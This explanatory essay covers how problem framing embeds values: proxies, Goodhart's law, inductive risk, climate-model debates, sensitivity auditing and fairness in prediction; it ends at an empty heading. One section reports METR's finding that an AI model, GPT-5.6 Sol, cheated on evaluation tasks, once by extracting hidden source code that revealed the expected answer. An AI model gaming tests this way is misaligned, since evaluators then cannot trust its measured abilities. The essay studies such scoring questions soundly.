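# How problem framing embeds values and decides which proxies an optimised system pursues

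## From a goal to a measurable objective

Problem framing, or problem formulation, is the work of turning a goal into a task that a computer system can optimise. An algorithm cannot act directly on goals such as hiring good staff or keeping a city's traffic flowing. Somebody has to decide what the system should predict or reward, for whom, over what period and from which data, and what it should ignore. These decisions begin before any model exists, and practitioners often revise them during a project. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, cite the statistician David Hand's view that mapping a client's problem onto a statistical question is among the hardest parts of an analysis. This step is still needed when a language model does the work, and *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) examines how such models handle it in risk prediction.

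### The steps of framing

Passi and Barocas describe an employer who hopes machine learning can help find "good" employees. This goal is still loose, and reasonable people will disagree about what "good" means, as Barocas and Selbst (2015) pointed out to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*. Some goals also conflict. A court system may want to detain fewer people before trial while still protecting the public, and Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) note in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that more data does not resolve such a conflict. Someone who objects to a goal will also object to a model that serves it well.

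The word "good" refers to a construct, something people care about but cannot observe directly. Suppose the employer is hiring sales staff and decides that "good" means personable. Nobody records personability, so the employer needs a measurement model, a set of assumptions that connects the construct to something observable. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) shows how much even the simplest such model assumes. To measure a person's socioeconomic status *s* by income *i*, an analyst may set *s* = *i*, which ignores wealth, education and occupation. The analyst may then treat recorded income as true income, which ignores any errors in the records. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting measure captures the construct. A poor choice of measure can introduce bias as well as noise. In an example from *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021),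 an employer who used past salary to measure quality would carry existing gender and racial pay gaps into the definition of a good employee.

The employer in Passi and Barocas's example settles on sales figures, which are easier to monitor than personality. Sales figures become the target variable, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict, and a "good" employee now means the applicant with the highest predicted sales. Personability no longer counts unless it raises sales, and neither does anything else a manager might value, such as honesty with customers or patience with trainees. Barocas and Selbst describe a tool from the company Evolv that estimated staff turnover instead, and there is no reason to expect that ranking applicants by turnover would give the same order as ranking them by sales.

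The choice of target also affects who gets the job. A target may be more common, easier to predict or more accurately recorded in some demographic groups than in others. Arrests, for instance, are a racially biased record of crime, and Passi and Barocas point out that a model trained to predict arrests reproduces that bias. Testing will not expose the bias, because the test data have the same biased labels. Chancellor (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, found that data scientists also weighed validity against simplicity, predictability, portability and resource requirements.

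A model also needs a population to learn from, and the employer has sales records only for people it hired. The training data therefore omits rejected applicants and people who never applied. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same gap, called selective labels, in courts and banks. A court cannot observe whether a detained defendant would have offended if released, and a bank cannot observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Even the records that exist partly reflect earlier decisions about the same people, a problem called decision dependency. For example, if managers gave their favourites the best territories, the sales records will overstate the favourites' talent.

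The period over which an outcome is measured also matters. Measuring sales in the first quarter favours people who close deals quickly, while measuring them over five years favours people who keep their clients. COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants in the US justice system, defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years, so later arrests do not count. Jacobs and Wallach also recount a Human Rights Watch finding about Universal Credit, a British benefits system that totalled wages over a rolling one-month window. A claimant who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and so lose benefit.

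Framing also determines which actions are available. The employer's system can recommend hiring or rejecting an applicant, but it can't recommend training a promising one unless someone adds that option. Mitchell and colleagues observe that research on pretrial decisions usually limits the choice to release or detention, leaving out text-message reminders of court dates and help with transport or childcare.

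Employers must also choose the model's inputs, the details about each applicant from which it makes its prediction. They cannot collect everything relevant, so they rely on information that is cheap to obtain. Barocas and Selbst give the example of a university's reputation, which may reveal little about skill at the job. A model that relies on it cannot distinguish able applicants who lack the credential from others who lack it. Some omissions are deliberate. Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors of turnover, but left it out because residential segregation ties distance to race.

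All of this ends up in the objective, the function that an optimiser maximises or minimises. For a model of sales it might be the mean squared error,

(1/*n*) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)²,

where *y*ᵢ is the actual sales figure of employee *i*, *ŷ*ᵢ the predicted one and *n* the number of employees. An error of a given size counts the same whoever bears it. Mitchell and colleagues list this symmetry among the assumptions behind standard evaluations of predictive models, and they doubt it in the case of loans: refusing someone a loan for education is likely to affect that person's life quite differently from refusing a similar sum for a holiday home. Standard evaluations also score each decision separately and in a single batch. They therefore miss the effect of one decision on another person, and they miss changes in behaviour over time.

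Systems that act over many steps, such as a self-driving car, have a reward function where a predictive model has a target variable. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, set out the standard form. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action *a* in each state *s*. The reward *R* gives a score to each pair of state and action, and the policy's return is

*J*(π, *R*) = (1 − γ) E[ Σ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ].

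This is the expected total of the scores, with the score at step *t* multiplied by γᵗ. The factor 1 − γ only rescales the total. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a time horizon, since a low γ gives the distant future almost no weight. The reward for a self-driving car would have to weigh arrival time against comfort and compliance with traffic law, and many such factors are difficult to measure. When nobody can write *R* down, developers often train a reward model on human judgements and use its score as the objective.

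The optimiser is the procedure that searches for whatever scores best, and optimisation pressure is how hard it searches. An employer who uses predicted sales to pick ten people applies a little pressure when choosing from twenty applicants and a great deal when choosing from twenty thousand, in which case all ten will have extreme scores. An omitted feature is something that matters to the true goal but does not appear in the objective. Losing it does not in itself lower the score, so a strong search will tend to sacrifice it wherever doing so raises the score even slightly. Several theorems state the precise conditions under which this happens.

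### Three kinds of proxy

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of a construct. Schools use test scores in place of education, and universities use citation counts in place of good research. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth distinguishes three ways a proxy can differ from what it replaces.

A subset proxy measures only some of the relevant features. If the true value of an employee is *x* + *y*, where *x* is sales and *y* is help to colleagues, the proxy is *x* alone. Two employees with equal sales get equal scores even if one has trained many of their colleagues.

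A proxy can also include every feature but weight them wrongly. The true value might be α*x* + β*y*, but nobody knows the weights α and β, so the employer uses the plain sum *x* + *y*. Suppose that sales matter three times as much as help, so that α = 3 and β = 1. An employee with *x* = 2 and *y* = 5 scores 7 on the proxy and beats a colleague with *x* = 4 and *y* = 2, who scores 6. Their true values are 11 and 14, so the proxy picks the wrong person.

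A correlated proxy need not contain any part of the goal. The employer cares about *x* and measures *y*, in the belief that the two rise and fall together. Laidlaw and colleagues give this kind a formal definition. They start from a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving, and look at the states and actions it produces. Across those, the proxy reward *R̃* and the true reward *R* must have a positive correlation *r*:

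E[ ((*R̃* − mean of *R̃*) / σ of *R̃*) × ((*R* − mean of *R*) / σ of *R*) ] = *r* > 0.

The formula takes each reward's distance from its own average, in units of its standard deviation σ, multiplies the two distances, and averages the product. One example from Laidlaw and colleagues is a traffic simulator in which average vehicle speed is a proxy for short commuting times. The two are correlated under typical human driving. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies to maximise the proxy, in this simulator and in three other realistic settings, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below the base policy's.

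Whether a measure captures part of the goal or only a sign of it depends on the construct. Sales figures are a subset proxy for an employer who wants people who are good for the firm, because sales are one part of that goal. If the employer wants personable staff instead, sales are only a sign of the goal.

In writing on discrimination, "proxy" often refers instead to a feature that can stand in for a protected trait, as a zip code can for race. Tschantz (2022) analyses that sense in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* and explicitly sets aside the measurement sense, in which reconviction within five years stands in for reoffending.

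### Goodhart's law

The best-known claim about proxies that become targets comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. *Goodhart's law* (2018) is a blog post that reproduces what appears to be the British economist Charles Goodhart's own account. According to that account, each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of counting the money in an economy) that had until then shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other disturbances could explain some of that, but the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates that the authorities had chosen as targets.

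Goodhart concluded at a conference in Sydney in July 1975 that a regularity seen in past data "will tend to collapse" when people start to rely on it as a means of control. A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first to refer to the law. The blog account calls the remark a throwaway line based on limited observation, so the original episode is weak evidence for such a widely used law. Most people now know it in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

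Goodhart's law concerns the difference between using a measure to describe and using it to steer. A regularity in the data may be genuine, but Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that it depends heavily on the institutions operating when the data were collected, and control can alter those conditions. An employer who reviews last year's sales to see how staff did is using the figures to describe. Once the employer hires and pays by the same figures, staff have a reason to push unsuitable products or claim a colleague's sale, and the link between sales and good work weakens. According to the account in *Goodhart's law*, the authorities can make the problem worse by overlooking manipulation because they want to show that they met their target.

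The relationship between proxy and goal can also fail without anyone cheating. A search procedure can break it by moving into situations that ordinary behaviour rarely produces, where the definition from Laidlaw and colleagues does not require the proxy and the goal to agree. When pushing a proxy further makes the true goal worse, the general term is proxy failure. In a trained AI system it is called reward hacking, where the system earns a high score through behaviour that its designers did not want.

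People who accept all of this still disagree about what framing involves. Some think that choosing what to model is already a value judgement, while others think modellers can describe the facts first and bring in values afterwards. A third group regards a bad proxy as a specification error that better design or more information can correct, and a fourth argues that there are some measures nobody should maximise.

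## The view that choosing what to model is a value judgement

Almost everyone agrees that values help to decide which questions people study. An employer who sets out to predict sales rather than honesty has already made a judgement about what matters. People disagree about whether values also enter the work that follows. The philosopher Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, describes the traditional account, in which values may select the problem, rule out unethical experiments and govern how society uses the results, but the reasoning in between proceeds without them. Those who think that modelling itself involves value judgements reject this division for two separate reasons, one about the risk of error and the other about what a model has to leave out.

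The values in question are ethical, social and political, such as concern for public health or for an industry's costs. Philosophers call them non-epistemic to distinguish them from epistemic values such as reliability, which help us gain knowledge and which both sides of the debate welcome in science.

### Rudner's argument from error

Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought that the usual arguments for values in science were too weak. People pointed out that scientists choose their problems, or that scientists are human and have biases. Opponents could answer that the choice of problem comes before the science begins, and that bias is a fault which good scientists try to reduce. Rudner wanted to find a value judgement that even a perfect scientist could not avoid. His argument runs as follows:

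1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.

It follows that scientists make value judgements in the course of doing science. In Rudner's examples from quality control, we want to be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but we can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

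A little decision theory makes the last step exact. Let *p* be the probability that a hypothesis is true, *a* the harm of accepting it if it is false, and *b* the harm of rejecting it if it is true. Suppose that a correct decision does no harm. The expected harm of accepting is then (1 − *p*)*a*, the expected harm of rejecting is *pb*, and accepting is the better choice when

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

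If passing a lethal drug is 999 times as bad as throwing away a safe one, the manufacturer should require a probability above 0.999 that the drug is safe. If the two possible mistakes about the buckles are equally bad, a probability above 0.5 is enough. The evidence helps to estimate the probability *p*, but it doesn't determine *a* and *b*, which measure how bad each mistake would be. An employer faces the same calculation when deciding how high an applicant's predicted chance of success must be.

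Critics have mostly attacked the claim that scientists accept hypotheses at all. Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should only report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Rudner had already argued that reporting a probability of *p* means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, which again requires judging whether the evidence is good enough. His answer works only if people can be uncertain about a probability as well as about the hypothesis itself. Parker and Winsberg (2017), in *Values and evidence*, note that an ideal reasoner could not be uncertain in this way, but they find it plausible that real scientists are.

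Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument is flawed and rebuilds it for scientists who advise governments. These advisers often have to report in a fixed format, such as a choice between "likely" and "very likely". According to Parker and Winsberg's summary of her argument, an adviser whose belief matches none of the options must make a value judgement to choose one. This version is narrower than Rudner's, but it is harder to rebut by appealing to probabilities, because the format requires advisers to choose.

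### Choices inside a study

The value judgement Rudner describes comes at the end of an inquiry, when a scientist accepts or rejects the result. Douglas argues that similar judgements arise much earlier. She takes the term inductive risk from the philosopher Carl Hempel. It means the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Hempel held that a value judgement can never be evidence for a scientific claim, but that scientists need values to set the rules for accepting one. Douglas applies his idea to the choice of method, the classification of data and the interpretation of results.

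Her main case is a 1978 study of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, by Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical. They gave rats one of three doses for two years and then examined the animals for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the liver results from female rats. Robert Squire re-examined the same liver slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven pathologists did so again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. Each reading gave different tumour counts. The seven pathologists disagreed among themselves and settled the classifications by majority vote.

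A pathologist who calls every borderline slide non-cancerous will miss some cancers. Dioxin will then look safer than it is, and regulators may allow too much of it. Calling every borderline slide cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous than it is and may burden industry with needless rules. The state of Maine, for example, relaxed its regulation after the 1990 reading. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would often help, but it could not work fully here because the two higher doses had visibly damaged the liver. An expert could recognise those slides, which included most of the borderline cases.

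Interpreting the counts involved a further choice. Some toxicologists assumed that dioxin causes no cancer below a certain dose, while others assumed that the risk shrinks with the dose but never reaches zero. The study could not show which assumption was right, because fifty rats per dose are too few to reveal a one-in-a-hundred rise in cancer. A rise that small would still matter a great deal in a population of millions. Countries that assumed a safe dose set limits about a hundred times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States.

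The philosopher Ernan McMullin argued that the people who apply science should be the ones to weigh such consequences. Douglas replies that they often cannot. By the time a regulator receives a tumour count, a pathologist has already decided how to classify the borderline slides. This is the most persuasive part of her case, and it also applies to machine learning. When annotators label borderline messages as abusive or harmless, the developers who train a model on those labels may never learn which messages were borderline.

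Douglas does not claim that all science works like this. When a scientist is almost certain, the consequences of error hardly matter, and research on the properties of atom beams may have no foreseeable effect outside physics. Her claim about the dioxin case concerns what the pathologists ought to have considered, given that they could foresee the effects of a mistake. The case does not establish what they actually considered.

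### The argument from representation

Parker and Winsberg start from the fact that every model simplifies, and that the simplifications people will tolerate depend on what they want the model for. Their argument does not depend on anyone comparing the consequences of two errors. A model of how a river rises after rain can represent the surrounding vegetation very crudely if it predicts the river level accurately, but the same model would be useless to someone studying the vegetation. Weather agencies likewise work hardest on rainfall and surface temperature in their own countries, because these affect people's daily lives more than the wind speed high above Antarctica does.

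An employer who cares most about teamwork would build a different model of the workforce from one who cares most about sales, and neither would necessarily be mistaken.

It might seem that values affect only the choice of topic here, which the traditional account already allows. Parker and Winsberg try to show that they also affect how scientists weigh evidence. Let *H* be a hypothesis, *e* a new piece of evidence and *B* everything the scientist already knows. Bayes' rule gives the probability of *H* after the evidence comes in:

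*p*(*H* | *e* & *B*) = *p*(*H* | *B*) × *p*(*e* | *H* & *B*) / *p*(*e* | *B*).

This formula has no term for values. But in hydrology, meteorology and climate science, nobody can calculate with the whole of *B*. Scientists instead calculate *p*(*H* | *e* & *B*′), where *B*′ leaves out some of what they know and replaces some of the rest with a simplified simulation. Their priorities shaped these simplifications, so scientists with other priorities would have built a different *B*′ and calculated a different probability from the same evidence and knowledge.

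This influence differs from wishful thinking, because a German agency that gives priority to accurate rainfall forecasts for Germany does not push the forecast for Hamburg towards rain or sunshine. The harm falls on people whose concerns had low priority. Parker and Winsberg imagine African countries that depend on global forecasts from Europe and North America, where modellers have put little effort into African rainfall. People in those African countries would get worse warnings of floods and droughts. In another of their examples, an ecosystem model lumps several species together, so a community that eats one of them cannot find out how a proposed policy would affect its food supply.

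### The dispute over climate models

Biddle and Winsberg had applied this kind of reasoning to climate science in 2009, and Winsberg later developed it. Parker reconstructs his argument in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*. Climate scientists run a collection of models, called an ensemble, and turn the spread of results into probabilities. The spread depends on past decisions about which physical processes to add to the models and how. The evidence often left those decisions open, and Winsberg holds that social values settled them. For instance, modellers gave priority to surface temperature and drought because these matter more to society than the height of a pressure surface in the upper atmosphere.

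The influence of early priorities is hard to remove later. A climate model may be decades old and the work of many teams. If an early team represented one process crudely, a later team may have adjusted another to compensate, so correcting only the first would make the model worse. To cancel out the old priorities, a scientist would need to know how each of these decisions affects the results today.

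Parker's main objection is that values need not settle an open modelling decision. A team may add a process because it already has the computer code, because its members know that process best, or because a leading group has just added it. She points out that Winsberg does not show case by case that social values were responsible, and that he says the original motives are mostly hidden. Majszak (2025) adds that climate scientists also draw on tacit knowledge and intuition, though he regards these as subjective in the same way as value judgements. The objection weakens the claim about motives, but it gives less support to the view that the models are neutral, since a model built for convenience will also represent some things better than others.

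Parker also argues that less precise estimates reduce this influence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports many conclusions in broad categories, such as "likely" for a probability above 66 per cent. In Parker and Winsberg's example, 22 per cent of model projections under the lowest emissions scenario showed warming of more than 2 °C by 2100, and the IPCC called such warming "unlikely". Under one of the higher scenarios, all of the projections did, and the IPCC called it "likely". Parker and Winsberg think the IPCC would probably have chosen the same category at 96 per cent, so a modest change in the models would not have changed the conclusion. However, the experts who choose the category must still judge how wrong the models could be, and much of their sense of this comes from working with those same models. Agreement among the models does not show how wrong they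 could be either, because they may share the same simplifications.

Parker's criticisms appeared in 2014, and three years later she and Winsberg defended the argument together in the more careful form given above. *Making Uncertainties Explicit*, a chapter on the same debate, concludes that scientists can report probabilities without value judgements in some settings, but only if their methods add little further uncertainty and nobody is likely to misunderstand or manipulate the report. It argues that climate science does not meet these conditions. The case that priorities affect climate probabilities is strong, but the size of the effect remains unclear, since neither Parker's article nor her paper with Winsberg estimates how far any particular probability has shifted.

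### Sensitivity auditing

If priorities are built into a model, one might hope to detect them by changing its assumptions and seeing what happens. Modellers already do something like this, under the name of sensitivity analysis. Suppose a model calculates an output *Y* from uncertain inputs *X*₁ to *X*ₖ. The analyst varies all the inputs together and works out how much of the variation in *Y* comes from each. A standard measure for input *i* is

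*S*ᵢ = Var( E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ] ) / Var(*Y*),

the share of the variance in the output that *X*ᵢ accounts for by itself. The method can reveal that a forecast depends almost entirely on one doubtful number. But it covers only the inputs on the analyst's list. Something that the modellers left out has no *S*ᵢ, however much it matters.

Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, therefore propose a broader check for models that inform public policy, called sensitivity auditing. An auditor asks who posed the question, whose concerns the model includes, and whether someone is using the mathematics to lend authority to a decision already made. The seven rules of auditing include looking for unstated assumptions and finding the sensitive ones before critics do. Saltelli and colleagues want affected citizens to take part along with experts from other fields.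 One error they hope to catch is a framing that excludes people with a legitimate stake in the problem. According to Saltelli and Puy, in *What can mathematical modelling contribute to a sociology of quantification?*, sensitivity analysis addresses the soundness of the method, while auditing addresses fairness and the norms a model relies on.

In one case, the Health Council of the Netherlands found in 2000 a fairly consistent association between living near overhead power lines and childhood leukaemia. The ministry asked a public health institute, RIVM, how many cases there would be if the lines were the cause. RIVM estimated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, against a national total of about 110. Other researchers later found 35 assumptions in the calculation, several of which the report had not stated. At a workshop that included RIVM's own experts, participants ranked the assumptions by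 their likely influence on the result. They ranked highest the assumption that the lines cause leukaemia at all, which the ministry had written into its question. The most influential assumptions also tended to have the weakest support, and the most troublesome were already present in figures that RIVM had taken from other studies.

Changing the numbers in RIVM's model would not have exposed an assumption that came with the request. The workshop did expose it, but people can find an assumption without knowing what should replace it. An audit also depends on who attends, so whoever chooses the participants must again decide whose concerns count.

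### Three ways to score cheating

Similar choices affect how people measure AI systems. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is not how long a model can keep running. In June 2026 METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

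METR normally counts cheating as failure. That rule gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

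The three rules suit different purposes. A company that wants to hand over programming work should count cheating as failure, since it has no use for a program that passes a test by copying the answer. Someone worried about what an unsupervised system could get around would want to study the successful cheats, though these show skill at finding loopholes rather than at the task. Discarding the runs is an attempt to measure how well the model does when it doesn't cheat. A defender of value-free measurement can therefore say that each figure simply measures something different. METR published all three figures, so readers can choose among them.

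Most comparisons between models use one headline figure. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's usual rule put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while the most generous rule implied a figure of nearly seven working weeks. Whoever picks the headline figure is therefore deciding whose question to answer first.

Inductive risk remains even once the purpose is fixed. METR wanted to know, among other things, whether the model could fully automate AI research. Underestimating the model's ability could lead a developer to skip precautions, and overestimating it could needlessly delay a useful product. METR concluded that the model could not do this, relying on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities instead of the disputed figures. Evaluators also have to decide which runs count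 as cheating. METR's definition covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids, and an evaluator applying it to a doubtful run is in much the same position as a pathologist with a borderline slide. So the scoring rule is relative to a purpose, but choosing that purpose, and which mistakes to risk in pursuing it, still takes a value judgement.

### Whether value-laden means arbitrary

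Even if values reach this far into modelling, modellers are not free to conclude whatever they like, because their values commit them to the threshold *a* / (*a* + *b*). Someone who believes that missing a carcinogen is 99 times as bad as a false alarm should treat a chemical as harmful once the probability that it causes cancer passes 1 per cent. If they insist on 95 per cent, they have made a mistake by their own standards, and anyone can point it out without sharing their values.

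Values also cannot take the place of evidence. Douglas distinguishes a direct role, in which a value is the reason for a choice, from an indirect one, in which it only helps to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Concern for people's welfare can directly justify refusing to run an experiment on them, but not believing that dioxin is harmless. Douglas agrees with Hempel that wanting something to be true is never a reason to believe it. A model's purpose also limits what counts as a good model, so a river model that gets river levels wrong is bad for predicting floods regardless of who funded it.

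Rudner thought the greater danger lay in ignoring the value judgements. He argued that scientists who refuse to think about them still make them, but by habit or intuition, and so leave part of their method out of control. Some scientists, for example, use a 5 per cent significance level because everyone else does, and Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about that level. He wanted scientists to state which value judgements they had made, and ultimately to work out which ones they ought to make. He believed the second task would require a science of ethics, which might take many generations just to get properly started.

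People can agree on all the evidence, reason without error and still disagree about how bad each mistake would be. Their disagreement need not be arbitrary, but more data will not end it. A pathologist or a team of programmers also has no obvious right to decide for everyone how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer. Saltelli and colleagues would involve the people affected in the modelling. Others would rather modellers supplied the facts and left the decision to someone accountable for it.

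## The view that facts can be modelled first and values added later

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey agreed with Rudner that nobody can accept a hypothesis without judging how bad a mistake would be, but concluded that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. They should report how probable each hypothesis is on the evidence, and the people who have to act can then combine that probability with their own view of the stakes. In machine learning, this means developers should build the most accurate predictor they can and leave the value judgements to whoever uses its predictions.

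### Jeffrey's reply to Rudner

Suppose a manufacturer tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no live virus. The whole batch is then probably, though not certainly, safe. Rudner would ask how bad a mistake would be, but Jeffrey pointed out that the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" does not specify what the vaccine is for. It might be given to children or to pet monkeys.

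Suppose the batch has a 0.99 probability of being safe. If giving a monkey bad vaccine is 9 times as bad as leaving it unprotected, the vet should use any batch whose probability of being safe is above 0.9. If giving a child bad vaccine is 999 times as bad as leaving the child unprotected, the doctor should require 0.999. The vet should therefore use this batch and the doctor should refuse it. A scientist who reports the probability lets both decide correctly, whereas accepting the hypothesis on their behalf would mislead the doctor and rejecting it would deprive the vet of a useful vaccine. Jeffrey noted that adopting the strictest standard doesn't solve the problem, because it gives the wrong answer to everyone with less at stake.

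The problem is worse for laws of nature, which bear on so many decisions that there is no single measure of how bad it would be to accept a false one. Jeffrey quoted the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who held that people decide on actions and never on hypotheses. A skater on a frozen lake need not be certain that the ice will hold. They have reason enough to skate if they think the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and if a soaking would be as bad as an afternoon's skating would be good.

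Jeffrey admitted that his proposal does not look much like ordinary science. Textbooks on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws and do not attach a probability to them. He also expected great practical difficulties, and he needed a satisfactory theory of what these probabilities are.

### Whether reporting a probability means accepting one

Rudner objected that reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis about it. Jeffrey answered that scientists have no more business accepting hypotheses about probabilities than accepting any others. His discussion of betting gives this answer some content, though by itself it sounds like a restatement of his position. On this account, reporting a probability is like quoting odds. A person who would offer odds of up to 4 to 1 that the ice will hold shows how confident they are by the odds they offer, without first having to accept a claim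 about their own confidence.

The comparison works better for one person's confidence than for a published figure. A developer whose model gives a probability of 0.99 has stopped collecting data, settled on a method and offered the number for others to rely on. Jeffrey considered a theory by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap on which the probability of a hypothesis, given the evidence, is a matter of logic. The theory allows many ways of assigning probabilities, and Carnap described the choice between them as a practical decision, so a scientist may still have something to accept. Jeffrey counted Rudner's objection among the weightiest against his own view and thought such difficulties might be fatal to it, but he denied that they could rescue the idea that scientists accept hypotheses.

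A more modest answer is that a probability need only be accurate enough for the decision. If the scientist reports that the batch has a probability of safety between 0.97 and 0.995, the vet can go ahead and the doctor should refuse, whatever the exact figure. A range from 0.97 to 0.9995 would leave the doctor without an answer. Choosing how wide to make the range is a judgement about error, so Rudner's point still holds, but that judgement affects a decision only when the range includes someone's threshold.

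Many statisticians of the time held that in some cases no probability can be justified. For such cases, Abraham Wald had proposed the minimax rule, which is to choose the procedure whose worst possible expected loss is smallest. Jeffrey objected that this amounts to assuming nature is hostile, though he allowed that extreme caution is sometimes wise. Applying Wald's rule also requires specifying the losses from the start, so the best procedure for vaccinating children may not be the best for vaccinating monkeys. Without probabilities, scientists therefore have nothing to pass on that is independent of the stakes.

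### One model with two thresholds

The division of labour is easiest to see in a model that makes the same kind of prediction many times. Suppose that a hospital's model estimates the probability *p* that a patient will become seriously ill overnight, and that the staff can send a nurse to check. A visit to a patient who would have been fine is a false alarm, with cost c_FP. Failing to visit a patient who becomes ill is a miss, with cost c_FN. Each cost measures how much worse the mistake is than the right decision for the same patient. The threshold from Rudner's argument applies here too, so the staff should send the nurse when

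*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

Both sides can use this rule, and they disagree about who should supply the costs.

Suppose two wards use the same model, and it gives a patient on each ward a probability of 0.3. On the first ward, a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, so the losses are 4 and 1 and the threshold for a visit is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. On the second ward, the two mistakes are equally bad, so the threshold is 0.5. On the first ward, a visit has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and no visit has an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the nurse should go. On the second ward, the expected losses are 0.7 and 0.3, so the nurse should not go.

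This arrangement lets a ward raise its threshold at once if a staff shortage makes false alarms more harmful, whereas a model trained only to answer "visit" or "don't visit" would need retraining. It also makes disagreements easier to locate. If two doctors disagree about whether to visit a patient whose estimated risk is 0.3, they can see that they agree about the patient's condition but differ about how harmful a miss would be.

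Facts and values separate cleanly only if the model's probabilities are accurate. About three in ten of the patients given a probability of 0.3 should become ill, and a simplified model will not achieve this for every kind of patient. Developers who know that most wards act when the probability reaches 0.2 may therefore work hardest on accuracy near 0.2. The costs behind that threshold would then influence the model by affecting where its errors fall.

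### Equity and the predictor

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2018) give the most direct version of this view in machine learning in *Algorithmic Fairness*. They argue that withholding race from a model's inputs, as developers worried about discrimination often do, may cause harm. In their view, a preference for fairness can change how a college uses its predictions, for instance by setting different admission thresholds for different groups, but it should not change the predictor.

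Their reasoning can be illustrated with a college that cares about how well its students perform and how many come from a disadvantaged group. Let *ŷ* be an applicant's predicted performance. The college can add a bonus λ to *ŷ* for each applicant from the disadvantaged group and admit the applicants with the highest totals, which is the same as giving that group a lower threshold. However large λ is, the college will still want the strongest applicants within each group, and it needs the most accurate *ŷ* to find them. The college's preference for equity therefore determines λ but doesn't affect how it should estimate *ŷ*.

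Withholding a group label can make predictions less accurate for the group it is supposed to protect. For example, if an employer's managers rate men fairly but give every woman the lowest rating, a model without access to gender will treat a low rating the same way for both and underestimate the women's future sales. With access to gender and enough data, the model can learn that ratings don't predict women's sales and rely on their past sales instead.

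Kleinberg and colleagues tested the idea on a US survey that followed a nationally representative sample of students from eighth grade in 1988 until 2000. They used data on the 4,274 white and 469 black students who had attended a four-year college. They predicted from school results and test scores whether a student's college grade point average (GPA) would fall below 2.75, and then simulated admissions with three predictors. The first used race, the second left it out, and the third left it out but adjusted the school data so that black and white students had the same averages.

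At the point where 14 per cent of admitted students would have a GPA below 2.75, the share of black students in the admitted class was 7 per cent with the race-blind predictor, 11 per cent with the adjusted data and 19 per cent with the predictor that used race. School results and test scores related to college grades differently for black and white students, so the race-blind predictor ranked some applicants inaccurately. It placed some black students in the second-highest of ten risk bands when the more accurate predictor, which used race, placed them in the lowest.

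The result is a strong argument against the assumption that ignoring race is always fairer. But it comes from simulated decisions and a fairly small number of black students, all of whom had got into college. Their grades may be a poor guide to how rejected applicants would have done.

The argument also assumes that equity concerns only who gets in and how well they do. Some people think it wrong to treat two applicants differently because of their race, whatever the effect on the admitted class. They object to any predictor that uses race, so no choice of threshold will satisfy them. In June 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled in a case against Harvard that affirmative action in college admissions was a form of racial discrimination. According to *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024), colleges must now remove race and ethnicity from the parts of the process that used to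 consider them. In this case, a court's value judgement determines which inputs a developer may use.

### Who decides which outcome to predict

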